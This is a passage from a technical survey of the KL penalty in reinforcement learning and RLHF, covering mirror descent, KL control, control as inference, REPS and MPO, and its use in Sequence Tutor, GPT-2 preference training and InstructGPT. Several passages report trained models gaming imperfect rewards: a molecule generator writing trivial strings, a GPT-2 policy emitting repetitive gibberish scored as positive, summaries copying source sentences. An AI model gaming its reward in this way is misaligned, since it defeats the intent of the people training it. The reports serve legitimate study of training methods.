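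With KL(π‖π_old) as the penalty, the link to mirror descent is exact, and the update finds the policy in the network's family closest to the normalised tilted policy π_old·exp(A/β). For tabular softmax policies, Hsu and colleagues also state that KL-penalised PPO and the natural gradient both give this tilted policy exactly. The result holds because F⁻¹g equals the advantages at every policy, as shown earlier. Hsu and colleagues attribute it to a constant Fisher matrix, but that matrix, diag(π) − ππᵀ, changes with the policy.

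From the mirror descent form Hsu and colleagues derive a convergence guarantee for families of policies that contain all mixtures of their members, which includes tabular softmax policies but not neural networks in general. At a given state, take the gap between the best policy's expected advantage and the current policy's. Its average over K updates of step size η is at most

ηB² + κ/η + KL(π_best‖π₀)/(ηK)

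Here B bounds the size of the advantages, κ measures how far each update is from its exact solution, and π₀ is the initial policy. Only the last term depends on π₀, and it vanishes as K grows. But with a fixed reference, the optimum π* contains π_ref as a factor however long training lasts.

Clipping lacks the guarantee, and Hsu and colleagues built a small example in which it fails. Of the 100 actions, half have a reward of zero, one has an average reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of about 0.5. PPO with clipping settled on a mediocre action in about half of the runs, while both versions of the KL penalty reliably found the best one. With a learning rate 100 times smaller, clipping still failed in 15% of runs. With 1,000 actions, the penalty found the best action in only about 30% of runs, and clipping in less than 10%.

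This happens because, under clipping, repeated passes over a batch can push the probability ratio of any action with a positive advantage to 1.2, even if the action is only slightly better than average. If the batch misses the best action, the ratios of the mediocre ones can all rise to this limit, making the best action less likely to be sampled next time. Under the KL penalty, the gradient for an action vanishes once its ratio reaches about exp(A/β), where A is its advantage. With β = 5, this ratio is 1.22 for an advantage of 1 but only 1.01 for an advantage of 0.05.

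Hsu and colleagues' other main example tests recovery from a bad step, using a policy over continuous actions that receives useful rewards only in a narrow interval and pure noise elsewhere. With clipping, the policy moved into the interval, but drifted out after about ten iterations and could not return. The KL penalty handled this better because a large step away from π_old produces a large gradient back towards it before the next batch is collected. On the standard robot tasks, the penalty performed about as well as clipping when they replaced the usual Gaussian policies with Beta distributions, which have a bounded range. They concluded that clipping's earlier advantage was specific to those benchmarks and to Gaussian policies.

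## KL control and control as inference, 2005 to 2019

Natural-gradient and trust-region methods measure each step from the current or previous policy. Control theorists studying robots and animal movement also arrived at a KL penalty, but they measured it from a fixed default behaviour. Their objective matches the RLHF objective in all but notation. They minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, and their default is usually how the system moves when nothing controls it.

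### Linearly solvable control

The standard tool of control theory is the Bellman equation. It defines the value of a state as the cost of being there plus the expected value of the next state, under the action that makes this sum smallest. Finding that action normally takes a search at every state. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), removed the search by letting the controller choose the probabilities of the next state directly. Write p(s′|s) for the passive dynamics, the probabilities that apply when the controller does nothing, and u(s′|s) for the probabilities it chooses. Each step then costs

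q(s) + KL(u‖p)

where q(s) is the cost of being in state s. Without the KL term, as *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) points out, the controller could put all its probability on the cheapest state. The term also makes physically impossible transitions infinitely expensive, so the controller cannot jump straight to its goal.

Todorov's *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009) illustrates the trade-off with a coin. Heads costs 1, tails costs nothing, and the passive coin is fair. Leaving the coin alone costs 0.5 on average. Forcing tails every time removes that cost but adds a KL divergence from the fair coin of log 2, or 0.69. The total cost is lowest, at 0.38, when heads has probability 0.27.

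For problems with many steps, let v(s) be the lowest expected total cost from state s onwards. The Bellman equation is

v(s) = q(s) + min over u of {KL(u‖p) + E_u[v(s′)]}

The part in braces is the penalised objective for a single choice with its sign reversed, where p is the reference, −v(s′) is the reward and β = 1. The best u is therefore the tilted distribution p(s′|s)·exp(−v(s′)), normalised, and the minimum is minus the logarithm of the normalising sum. Substituting this and writing z(s) for exp(−v(s)) gives

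z(s) = exp(−q(s)) · Σ p(s′|s)·z(s′)

This equation has no minimisation and is linear in the unknown z, so solving one set of linear equations gives the solution. Todorov used this method to compute shortest paths on a map of 190,914 internet routers about five times as fast as dynamic programming, and rounding the results gave every path length exactly.

Applying the equation repeatedly shows that z(s) is the average of exp(−total cost) over trajectories that start at s and follow the passive dynamics. So in principle one can work out the value of optimal behaviour by observing the uncontrolled system.

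In *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (2005), Kappen had already found a similar result for continuous motion, such as that of a particle pushed by random noise and a controller. The controller's penalty is quadratic in its push, and the equation becomes linear if the weight of the penalty in each direction is inversely proportional to the strength of the noise there. A KL penalty has this property automatically, because a push that the noise could easily have produced barely changes the distribution of next states.

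In Kappen's equations the noise acts as a temperature, much like β in RLHF, and it can change the best control. In one example, a particle heads for a barrier with two narrow openings. Without noise, the best control aims for one opening from the start, but with noise it steers between them and turns toward one only when little time is left, since the noise may carry the particle to one of them anyway.

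In a second barrier example, averaging over passive trajectories works poorly because most of them hit the barrier. With 100,000 passive trajectories, Kappen's cost estimates were still wrong by up to about 6 for some starting points. With only 100 trajectories per starting point, steered towards the openings and reweighted to correct for the steering, the largest error was about 0.1. Sampling from a language model's reference policy has the same problem when good responses are rare under that policy.

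In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) applied the penalty to whole trajectories and named the approach KL control. The expected cost, including the penalty, becomes the KL divergence between the distribution of controlled trajectories and the passive distribution weighted by exp(−cost). The optimum is the weighted distribution after normalisation, which is the tilted reference with trajectories in place of responses. Computing it is a probabilistic inference problem, so standard approximate inference methods apply. In a block-stacking task, belief propagation (which passes local messages between variables) converged only on small instances, while a slower generalisation found a correct plan every time.

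Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, objected that KL control assumes the controller can produce any distribution over next states. Their counterexample is a position that changes by a chosen push plus random noise. If the noise has variance 1 and the cost is half the squared position, the KL-control solution has variance 1/2. No real controller can achieve this, because a push can't cancel noise that arrives after it.

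The objection does not apply to a language model. Its action is the next token and its next state is the text with that token added, so choosing a distribution over tokens is the same as choosing one over next states. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* uses the same equivalence to rederive Todorov's equation, with a "default policy" in place of the passive dynamics.

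### Reward as the probability of success

Control as inference derives the same objective from probability theory. It assumes that the task succeeded and infers which actions probably led to the success, instead of searching for the actions that maximise reward. The review *What is value* traces the idea to early work by Cooper and by Shachter, who replaced reward with an extra random variable. Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) is a full tutorial. The argument is short when the action is a whole response.

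Start with a prior: before anything is known about success, responses follow the reference policy π_ref(y|x). Then introduce a binary optimality variable O, which equals 1 when the response succeeds, and define its likelihood as

P(O=1 | x,y) = exp((r(x,y) − r_max)/β)

Subtracting r_max, the highest possible reward, keeps this probability from exceeding 1. Now condition on O = 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, and r_max cancels:

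P(y | x, O=1) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

This posterior is the tilted reference π*. In the toy example, responses A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 1, their success probabilities are 0.14, 0.37 and 1. If responses are drawn from the reference and each is kept with its success probability, about 38% are kept. A, B and C make up 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 of these, which are their probabilities under π*.

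Since Z(x) is too large a sum to compute, variational inference approximates the posterior with a distribution π that is easy to sample from. It does so by maximising a lower bound on the log-probability of success. That probability can be written as an average over π:

P(O=1 | x) = E_π[π_ref(y|x) · P(O=1 | x,y) / π(y|x)]

The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

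log P(O=1 | x) ≥ E_π[r(x,y)]/β − KL(π‖π_ref) − r_max/β

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound. Multiplying it by β and dropping the constant gives the penalised RLHF objective. The gap between the two sides is KL(π‖π*), as in the earlier proof.

Levine uses a uniform prior over actions, which turns the KL penalty into an entropy bonus. This loses no generality, because using π_ref as the prior is equivalent to adding β·log π_ref to the reward. Levine also acknowledges that the exponential likelihood can look arbitrary. O is never observed, and a different likelihood would lead to a different objective, so the derivation is weak evidence that this objective is the right one. The derivation is useful in practice because it makes approximate inference methods candidate training algorithms.

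### Luck in random environments

Conditioning on success can overvalue risky actions when outcomes are random. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 1, or a gamble worth 4 with probability 0.1 and −2 otherwise. The gamble is worth −1.4 on average. But conditioning on success changes the probabilities of outcomes as well as actions, and with β = 1 it raises the gamble's chance of winning from 0.1 to about 0.98. Under exact inference, the gamble's value is log(0.1·e⁴ + 0.9·e⁻²) ≈ 1.7, which is more than the safe action's. If the default policy picks the two actions equally often, the gamble's posterior probability is 67%.

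Levine explains that exact inference in effect lets the agent influence the environment, subject to a penalty. The remedy is to fix the transition probabilities in the approximating distribution at their true values and vary only the policy. The gamble then has its correct value of −1.4, and the agent takes it only 8% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise calls the optimism an artefact of exact inference.

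This problem does not arise for a language model, because appending a token to a text has only one possible result. Exact inference therefore cannot assume lucky outcomes, and it gives the same answer as the restricted version. Prompts arrive at random, but RLHF has a separate posterior for each prompt, so inference never shifts probability towards the easy ones. Outcomes become random again if the model calls a search engine or converses with a user, since the replies come from outside the policy. The penalised objective is still sound then, but it no longer corresponds to exact conditioning on success.

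### From whole responses to tokens

To get the probability of the next token from the posterior over whole responses, let s be the prompt plus the text so far and a the next token, and assume that the only reward, r(x,y), arrives at the end, with no discounting. The KL divergence over responses splits into a sum over tokens, so one can solve the problem backwards from the last token.

At the last token, let Q(s,a) be the reward of the completed response. Choosing that token is a penalised problem with a single step, and the earlier proof gives its best achievable value:

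V(s) = β · log E_{a~π_ref}[exp(Q(s,a)/β)]

This is the soft value of s. One token earlier, Q(s,a) is the soft value of the text with a added, because that is the best penalised reward still available after a. The same formula then gives V at that position, and so on back to the prompt. At every position the optimal policy is

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β)

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) states both formulas for a language model's reasoning steps. The value is "soft" because it lies between the average of Q under the reference and the maximum of Q, approaching the average when β is large and the maximum when β is small. The recursion is Todorov's linear equation with exp(V/β) in place of z.

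Multiplying the token probabilities along a response recovers the response-level result. Each Q equals the next V, so the intermediate values cancel, leaving

π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x,y) − V(x))/β)

This is the tilted reference, with V(x) = β·log Z(x). A penalty on whole responses and a penalty at every token therefore have the same optimum.

In the toy example, suppose response A is the single token "No", and B and C both begin with "Yes". The reference gives "No" and "Yes" probability 0.5 each, and after "Yes" it continues to B with probability 0.6 and to C with 0.4. With β = 1, the soft value after "Yes" is log(0.6·e¹ + 0.4·e²) ≈ 1.52, a little above the mean reward of 1.40. The optimal policy produces "Yes" with probability 0.82 and then continues to C with probability 0.64, so C has probability 0.53, as before. "Yes" has no reward of its own and becomes more likely only because its soft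 value depends on the continuations. Sequence Tutor, a 2017 method, brought this kind of KL control to neural networks that generate sequences.

### Exponential weights inside a trust region

Two robotics methods use the same exponential weighting to control the size of an update. Peters, Mulling and Altun (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, introduced REPS to limit how much information a policy loses when it changes. van Hoof, Neumann and Peters (2017), in *Non-parametric Policy Search with Limited Information Loss*, explain the danger: with little data, a greedy update can abandon states in which the robot happened to try only bad actions. REPS therefore maximises expected reward subject to

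KL(p_π(s,a)‖q(s,a)) ≤ ε

where q is the distribution of states and actions in the data and p_π is the one the new policy would produce. A further constraint ensures that p_π is consistent with how the environment behaves. The solution is

p_π(s,a) ∝ q(s,a) · exp(δ(s,a)/η)

Here δ is the reward plus the expected value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. In each round, the algorithm minimises a single function to find η and the value function, weights each sample by exp(δ/η), and fits a new policy to the weighted samples.

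The temperature η plays the role of β, but the user chooses the limit ε and the algorithm computes η. In the toy example, a limit of 0.32 nats gives η = 1 and a limit of 0.92 nats gives η = 0.5. If every reward doubles, η doubles and the update stays the same, whereas a fixed β would let the policy move further. Unlike TRPO's constraint, this one covers states as well as actions, so it limits how far an update can change which states the robot visits.

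q usually comes from recent policies, so the anchor moves as training goes on. van Hoof and colleagues note that the policy typically converges slowly towards a deterministic one that maximises reward. The KL limit slows this process without changing where it leads.

In *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) derived a related method, MPO, from the evidence lower bound. MPO alternates between improving the two distributions in the bound, an approximating distribution q and a prior π. This is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard way of fitting models with unobserved variables.

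The first step, the E-step, holds the prior at π_old and reweights its actions:

q(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/η)

A second network estimates Q, the expected future reward of an action, and a limit on KL(q‖π_old) determines η, as in REPS. This gives weights only for sampled actions, so the M-step trains the policy network to imitate the weighted samples, producing a policy that can act in new states. A limit on KL(π_old‖π) keeps the network from overfitting a small sample. A follow-up, *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (2018), derives this second limit from a prior that favours parameters whose policy stays close to the old one. The E-step uses the same direction of the KL divergence as the RLHF penalty, while the M-step uses the opposite direction, as TRPO does.

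Unlike REPS, MPO keeps the stored data's distribution of states and changes only the choice of action. It uses the learned Q to compare many actions in the same state without trying them, and it can learn from data that older policies collected. Abdolmaleki and colleagues report that MPO often solved simulated control tasks an order of magnitude faster than the best earlier methods. They also point out that if q is a network, the M-step is unnecessary and the E-step closely resembles TRPO or PPO.

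KL control keeps the same prior throughout, while MPO replaces it after every round, which has the same effect as repeatedly resetting the reference policy in RLHF. Rawlik and colleagues had already studied this kind of repeated replacement. They proved that the expected cost never rises from one round to the next, and conjectured that the policy converges to the best actions among those the initial policy could take. If the conjecture holds, the initial policy restricts the final one only by ruling out actions to which it gave zero probability.

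### Learned default policies

The default policy comes from physics in Todorov's problems and from supervised training in RLHF, but it can also be learned during reinforcement learning. Distral, which Teh and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a separate policy for each of several tasks and penalises each one for its KL divergence from a shared default. The default learns to imitate the task policies.

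At each state, the default that minimises the average KL(π_task‖π_default) is the average of the task policies. Suppose a robot learns to reach two different goals in a maze. In a corridor that leads to both, each task policy moves forward with probability 0.9. The default learns to do the same, so the penalty there is zero. At a junction, one task policy turns left with probability 0.9 and the other turns right with the same probability. The default gives each direction probability 0.5, and each task policy incurs a penalty of 0.37 nats. The penalty thus encourages every task policy to adopt the behaviour the tasks have in common, and it is positive only where the task policies differ.

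This works only because the default's input does not include which task the robot is doing. If it did, the default could copy each task policy exactly, and the penalty would vanish. In *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019), Galashov and colleagues made this restriction a general design choice by hiding part of the policy's input from the default. A default that receives the positions of a robot's joints but not the location of its goal can learn how to walk but not where to go. For the best such default, the average penalty equals the information that the policy's actions carry about the hidden input, which at the junction is again 0.37 nats. The default needs enough input to learn useful behaviour it can pass on, but not so much that it can copy the policy.

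In RLHF, the reference receives the same prompt as the policy. The KL penalty keeps constraining the policy only because the reference is frozen. If the reference kept learning from the policy, the two could eventually match, and the penalty would fall to zero.

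## The penalty enters language-model training, 2016 to 2022

KL control reached neural text generation by way of music. In *Sequence Tutor*, which first circulated in 2016, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) started with a recurrent network that had learned from 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. Its own melodies wandered, and 63% of its notes belonged to passages that repeated one note excessively. The team wrote a reward based on rules of music theory, such as staying in key, resolving large leaps and repeating short motifs, with a penalty of 100 for each excessive repetition. Such rules describe good music only in part, so the team kept a frozen copy of the network as the prior policy p and trained another copy to maximise

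E[r]/c − KL(π‖p)

Multiplying by c turns this into the RLHF objective, with p as the reference policy and c as β. They chose c = 0.5 by ear.

Training almost eliminated the repeated notes. In the two more successful of three versions, it also raised the share of notes belonging to a motif from 6% to about 75%. When the team trained on the rules without the prior, the melodies lost most of their resemblance to the songs. The frozen network gave their notes an average log-probability of −3.65, about the same as a uniform distribution over the 38 possible actions would give. In 192 paired comparisons, listeners preferred all three tuned versions to the original network. They did not hear the melodies trained without the prior, so the study supports using the rewards but does not test whether the prior improved the music.

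The versions also differed in how much of the KL penalty they used. The penalty has two parts:

−KL(π‖p) = E[log p] − E[log π]

The log p term rewards notes that are likely under the prior, and −E[log π] is the policy's entropy, which rewards variety. One version dropped the entropy term, so its optimum is a single best sequence. In the toy example, where A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, reward plus log-probability is −0.69 for A, −0.20 for B and 0.39 for C. The policy would always give C, whereas the full penalty with β = 1 gives it a probability of 0.53. Listeners still rated the version without the entropy term about as highly as the better of the two versions with the full penalty. That is only weak evidence against the entropy term, because the team sampled the melodies from a softened form of the policy, which restored some variety.

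A further experiment, on character strings that encode molecules, exposed a limit of the KL penalty, which does little against an exploit that the reference policy already produces often. The reward favoured valid, drug-like molecules that are easy to make. During development, the model could score well by writing a lone N or a long chain of carbon atoms, and the team had to patch the reward. In the final run, the share of valid molecules rose from 30% to 36%, but the molecules became simpler, and one measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Jaques and colleagues attribute this partly to the reference policy, under which carbon is a very likely character.

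### Chatbots and overestimated replies

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the same objective to chatbots. They collected about 14,000 exchanges between people and more than 40 dialogue models, and computed rewards from the text for positive sentiment, longer conversations, laughter (the number of times the user typed "ha") and questions from the chatbot.

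Training used only this fixed collection, with no new conversations to correct mistakes. This is risky for Q-learning because it favours the word with the highest estimated value. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, that is often a word that the data barely cover and whose value the network has overestimated. A penalty toward a pretrained dialogue model steers the policy back to words that are plausible in context.

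Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and always wrote the maximum of 30 tokens, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". With it, the chatbot wrote realistic sentences and became polite and cheerful. Crowdworkers scored each chatbot from 1 to 7 on five qualities. The totals were between 11 and 12 for the unpenalised Q-learning models and between about 14 and 15 for the penalised ones. The penalty had prevented most of the damage from an imperfect reward. According to a footnote, the penalised chatbots drew more positive reactions from users than the pretrained model did, but their quality ratings were no better.

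### GPT-2 trained on human preferences

Ziegler and colleagues took their penalty from these two papers and combined it with a large pretrained language model and a reward learned from human comparisons. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks: continuing book passages in a positive tone, continuing them with vivid physical description, summarising news articles, and summarising Reddit posts.

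The penalty was meant to act as an entropy bonus, to keep the policy where the reward model was valid and, in the style tasks, to keep the text coherent. In a run without the penalty, with a sentiment classifier's output as the reward, the policy answered different prompts with the same line, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated such text 99.97% likely to be positive. Adding only an entropy bonus produced slightly more varied gibberish with about the same score. Keeping the text natural therefore also requires the log p term, which the melody model had used by itself.

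Ziegler and colleagues write the penalty over the whole response. Since the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, a program can also charge it one token at a time, as OpenAI later did for InstructGPT. The reward for token t is then

−β·log(π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)/π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

and the last token also receives the reward model's score. Neither team discounted later rewards, so the token rewards add up to the same total as before. Charging by token makes it easier to assign credit. When PPO estimates the advantage of a token, it can leave out the penalties for earlier tokens, which that token did not affect, and this removes some noise.

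Labellers preferred the continuations of a model trained with 5,000 human comparisons to those of the original model 88% of the time for positive tone and 86% for description. In summarisation, the policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news, probably because some labellers used copying as a quick check for accuracy. The penalty did not prevent the copying, which the original model already did some of the time, much as carbon was already common in the molecule experiment.

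A programming error showed that the penalty preserves fluency even when the reward is bad. The error reversed the sign of the reward, but the penalty still pulled the policy toward natural language. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only fluent, sexually explicit text.

### Adjusting β to reach a target divergence

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β during training:

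e = clip((KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_new = β·(1 + 0.1·e)

Suppose the target is 10 nats, the measured divergence is 13 nats and β is 0.1. The relative error is (13 − 10)/10 = 0.3, which the clip reduces to 0.2. The new β is 0.1 × (1 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.102. If the measured divergence were 9 nats instead, the error would be −0.1 and β would fall to 0.099.

The clip limits each change to 2%, so β needs at least 35 updates to double. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, which makes the error −1 before clipping. The controller therefore starts by loosening the penalty and continues as long as the divergence is below the target.

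This target applies to the total distance from a fixed reference, unlike the target in PPO's adaptive penalty. The developer chooses the divergence, and training adjusts β to match it, much as REPS computes its temperature. If β converges, the optimum is still a tilted version of the reference.

The KL targets were 10 nats for positive tone and 6 nats for description. Each continuation had 24 tokens, so 10 nats is about 0.4 nats per token. Sampling from the reference and keeping only responses from a set whose total probability under the reference is 1 in 22,000 would also give a divergence of 10 nats.

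For summaries, the team used fixed coefficients of 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Choosing a fixed coefficient still takes some judgement about how far the policy should move from the reference. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a later OpenAI paper whose settings follow *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describes choosing the coefficient β ad hoc to keep the KL in a range that seemed reasonable, with 0.02 used for most runs.

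### InstructGPT's coefficient and its pretraining data

InstructGPT also used a β of 0.02. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that human ratings of the model's responses were best when β was about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor when it was 0 (no penalty) or 2.

The penalty did not preserve everything that the pretrained model could do. Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts lowered scores on several public tests, a loss that the paper calls an "alignment tax". To reduce it, the team added another term to the objective:

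γ·E[log π(x)], with x drawn from GPT-3's pretraining text

This term rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well. Its coefficient γ, which is not the discount factor, was 27.8. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | RL with KL penalty | RL with KL penalty and pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
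| DROP, reasoning over passages (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (% correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Adding pretraining data recovered most of the losses, and labellers liked the responses about as much as before. Increasing the KL penalty instead did not achieve the same result. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the team left out the pretraining data and raised β as far as 2, 100 times its usual value, using the pretrained model as the reference. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. With β at its usual value, a pretraining coefficient of 20 or more restored both scores with little reduction in reward.

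There are two likely reasons for the difference. First, the KL penalty averages over the policy's responses to customers' prompts, so it does not directly limit how the policy changes on other inputs, such as the passages in a reading test. Pretraining text covers a far wider range of inputs. Second, the pretraining term measures divergence in the opposite direction. Maximising E[log π(x)] over pretraining text minimises the forward KL from the distribution of that text to the policy, which penalises the policy much more heavily than the reverse KL does for assigning low probability to text that is common in the pretraining data. The experiments changed both together, so they do not show which mattered more.

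The extra data roughly doubled the training time. Training still needed a penalty, since the runs in the rating experiment included pretraining data and did badly with β = 0. When the team trained the small model for twice as long, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP fell slightly below GPT-3's again.

### Two anchors in one update

InstructGPT's training discouraged the policy from moving far from two others: a recent copy of itself, π_old, through PPO's clipping, and the supervised model, through the KL penalty. Each batch contained 512 responses from the current policy, which then served as π_old for eight gradient steps. Over a run of 256,000 responses, π_old changed about 500 times, while the supervised model stayed the same.

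The combined effect is easier to analyse if a KL penalty toward π_old takes the place of clipping. Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, use such an update in their theoretical analysis. In the notation used here, each update maximises

E[Q] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) − (1/η)·KL(π‖π_old)

where Q is the estimated value of an action and η is the step size. Writing out both divergences and collecting the terms in log π gives

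E[Q + β·log π_ref + (1/η)·log π_old − (β + 1/η)·log π]

Dividing by β + 1/η does not move the maximum. What remains is, up to a constant, minus the KL divergence from π to the distribution proportional to

exp((Q + β·log π_ref + (1/η)·log π_old)/(β + 1/η))

As in the proof for the tilted reference, the best π is therefore this distribution itself. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by η gives the usual form:

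π_new ∝ π_ref^(ηβ/(1+ηβ)) · π_old^(1/(1+ηβ)) · exp(ηQ/(1+ηβ))

The exponents of π_ref and π_old sum to one, and a larger ηβ shifts weight from the previous policy to the reference.

To find where training ends, treat the whole response as one action, so that Q is simply the reward r. The policy stops changing when π_new and π_old are the same policy π. Substituting π for both and dividing by π^(1/(1+ηβ)) leaves

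π^(ηβ/(1+ηβ)) ∝ π_ref^(ηβ/(1+ηβ)) · exp(ηr/(1+ηβ))

Raising both sides to the power (1+ηβ)/(ηβ) gives

π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β)

This is the tilted reference π*, which does not depend on η. The step size η does affect how quickly the policy approaches π*. With w = ηβ/(1+ηβ), the update is π_new ∝ π*^w · π_old^(1−w), so each update closes a fraction w of the remaining log-odds gap to π*. In the toy example, training from the reference gives response C the following probabilities.

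| Updates | β = 1, η = 1 | β = 1, η = 0.1 | β = 0, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.99 |

Both runs with β = 1 end at 0.53. The last column shows a run restrained only by the previous policy. At the tenth update it reaches the policy where the other two runs end, then continues toward always giving C.

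PPO-based RLHF usually differs from this ideal in one detail. The program computes the penalty when it samples the batch, using π_old, and then holds it fixed during the update. An exact update of that kind maximises E[r − β·log(π_old/π_ref)] − (1/η)·KL(π‖π_old), which gives

π_new ∝ π_ref^(ηβ) · π_old^(1−ηβ) · exp(ηr)

The fixed point is again π*, but each update now closes a fraction ηβ of the gap. If ηβ exceeds 1, the policy overshoots, and if it exceeds 2, the overshoots grow and training diverges. Nash-MD, an algorithm that learns from preferences without a reward model, has the same structure. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that Nash-MD takes each mirror descent step from a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference.

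When each token is a separate action, the fixed point is π* only if Q also subtracts the penalties on later tokens. The Q in the analysis by Chang and colleagues adds up only future rewards. Suppose again that A is the single token "No", while B and C both begin with "Yes". With β = 1, a Q without the later penalties gives "Yes" a probability of 0.84, compared with 0.82 under π*, because it leaves out the later penalty for shifting probability from B toward C. Lang and colleagues include the future penalties in their Q and prove that the reward-based version of their algorithm converges to the optimal policy. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) also builds the penalty into token-level values, and in its experiments with a one-billion-parameter model the method was competitive with PPO.

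A real run stops after a finite number of updates, so the previous policy can still affect the result. Starting from the reference, n updates of the idealised method that penalises both divergences lead to π_ref·exp(r/β′), normalised, where

β′ = β/(1 − (1+ηβ)⁻ⁿ)

Since β′ is larger than β, stopping early has the same effect as a stronger penalty. Each policy along this path still earns the highest reward possible at its KL divergence. Stopping early on this path therefore cannot explain why the policies that Ziegler and colleagues trained earned less than the optimal reward at a given KL, so their training must have followed a less efficient path.

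## RLHF as Bayesian inference, from 2022

Most early papers defended the KL penalty on the practical grounds that it kept text fluent and limited over-optimisation. Korbak and colleagues argued in 2022 that it also has a theoretical justification, because it turns RLHF into Bayesian inference. Maximising reward alone leads to distribution collapse, whereas the optimum of the penalised objective is the reference tilted by exp(r/β). They treat this factor as evidence that updates the reference, so training is variational inference, as in control as inference.

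Collapse onto a single response can be acceptable if that response really is the best. A program that finds the shortest path through a maze, for example, should return that path every time. Korbak and colleagues accept that people who ask for a translation or a summary may want only the best one, but they still see value in a full distribution. Its probabilities can show how uncertain the model is, and the single most probable output is often worse than one chosen by comparing many samples. For a story or a joke, people usually want variety as well. A reward that scores one response at a time doesn't favour variety, since ten copies of a good joke get the same total reward as ten different jokes of the same quality. A developer could therefore also reduce repetition by scoring sets of responses, without any reference policy.

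The Bayesian reading splits fine-tuning into modelling, which is choosing the target distribution, and inference, which is finding a policy close to it. If a chatbot must never swear, for example, the target can be the normalised product π_ref·b, where b is 0 for responses that contain a swear word and 1 for all others. This target rules out swearing and leaves the relative probabilities of the other responses unchanged. When a trained model behaves badly, either the target was wrong or training failed to reach it, and the two faults need different remedies.

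Korbak and colleagues also claim that RLHF succeeds because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward. They argue that maximising reward without a divergence leads to degenerate text, while some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. The argument is weaker than they suggest. As β shrinks towards zero, the tilted reference concentrates on the highest-reward response, so a method could match its target perfectly and still collapse. The text stays varied only if the target is varied, which depends partly on the reward.

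### What the reward is evidence for

Bayes' rule needs a likelihood, the probability of some observation given each response. In an example from Korbak and colleagues, the reward r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, so exp(r) is the likelihood. At β = 1, the posterior is then the reference policy's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

A reward model fitted to comparisons has no such direct reading. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the natural event to condition on is that a labeller prefers the response to some fixed alternative, which has probability σ(r − r₀), where r₀ is the alternative's reward. In the toy example, responses A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the alternative has reward 1, conditioning on this event gives (0.31, 0.35, 0.34), a much weaker update than RLHF's tilted reference at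 β = 1, which is (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). The two agree closely only when the alternative is so much better than every response that labellers almost always prefer it, because σ(z) is close to eᶻ when z is very negative.

Dividing the reward by β raises the likelihood to the power 1/β, as Bayes' rule would for 1/β independent observations with the same likelihood. InstructGPT's β of 0.02 counts each reward-model score 50 times. If labellers prefer one response to another 73% of the time, the odds of the preferred response over the other are multiplied by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The log-probabilities of long responses under the reference can easily differ by 50 nats, so this factor is less extreme than it sounds. But the score is not based on 50 independent observations, and any error in it also counts 50 times. In practice β expresses how far the developer trusts the reward, and Korbak and colleagues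 concede that their view gives limited guidance on choosing such settings.

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes alignment as a series of Bayesian updates, in which the posterior from one stage becomes the prior, or reference policy, for the next. This is sound if each stage brings new evidence. But resetting the reference while keeping the same reward counts the old evidence again, so n rounds count it n times, which has the same effect as dividing β by n.

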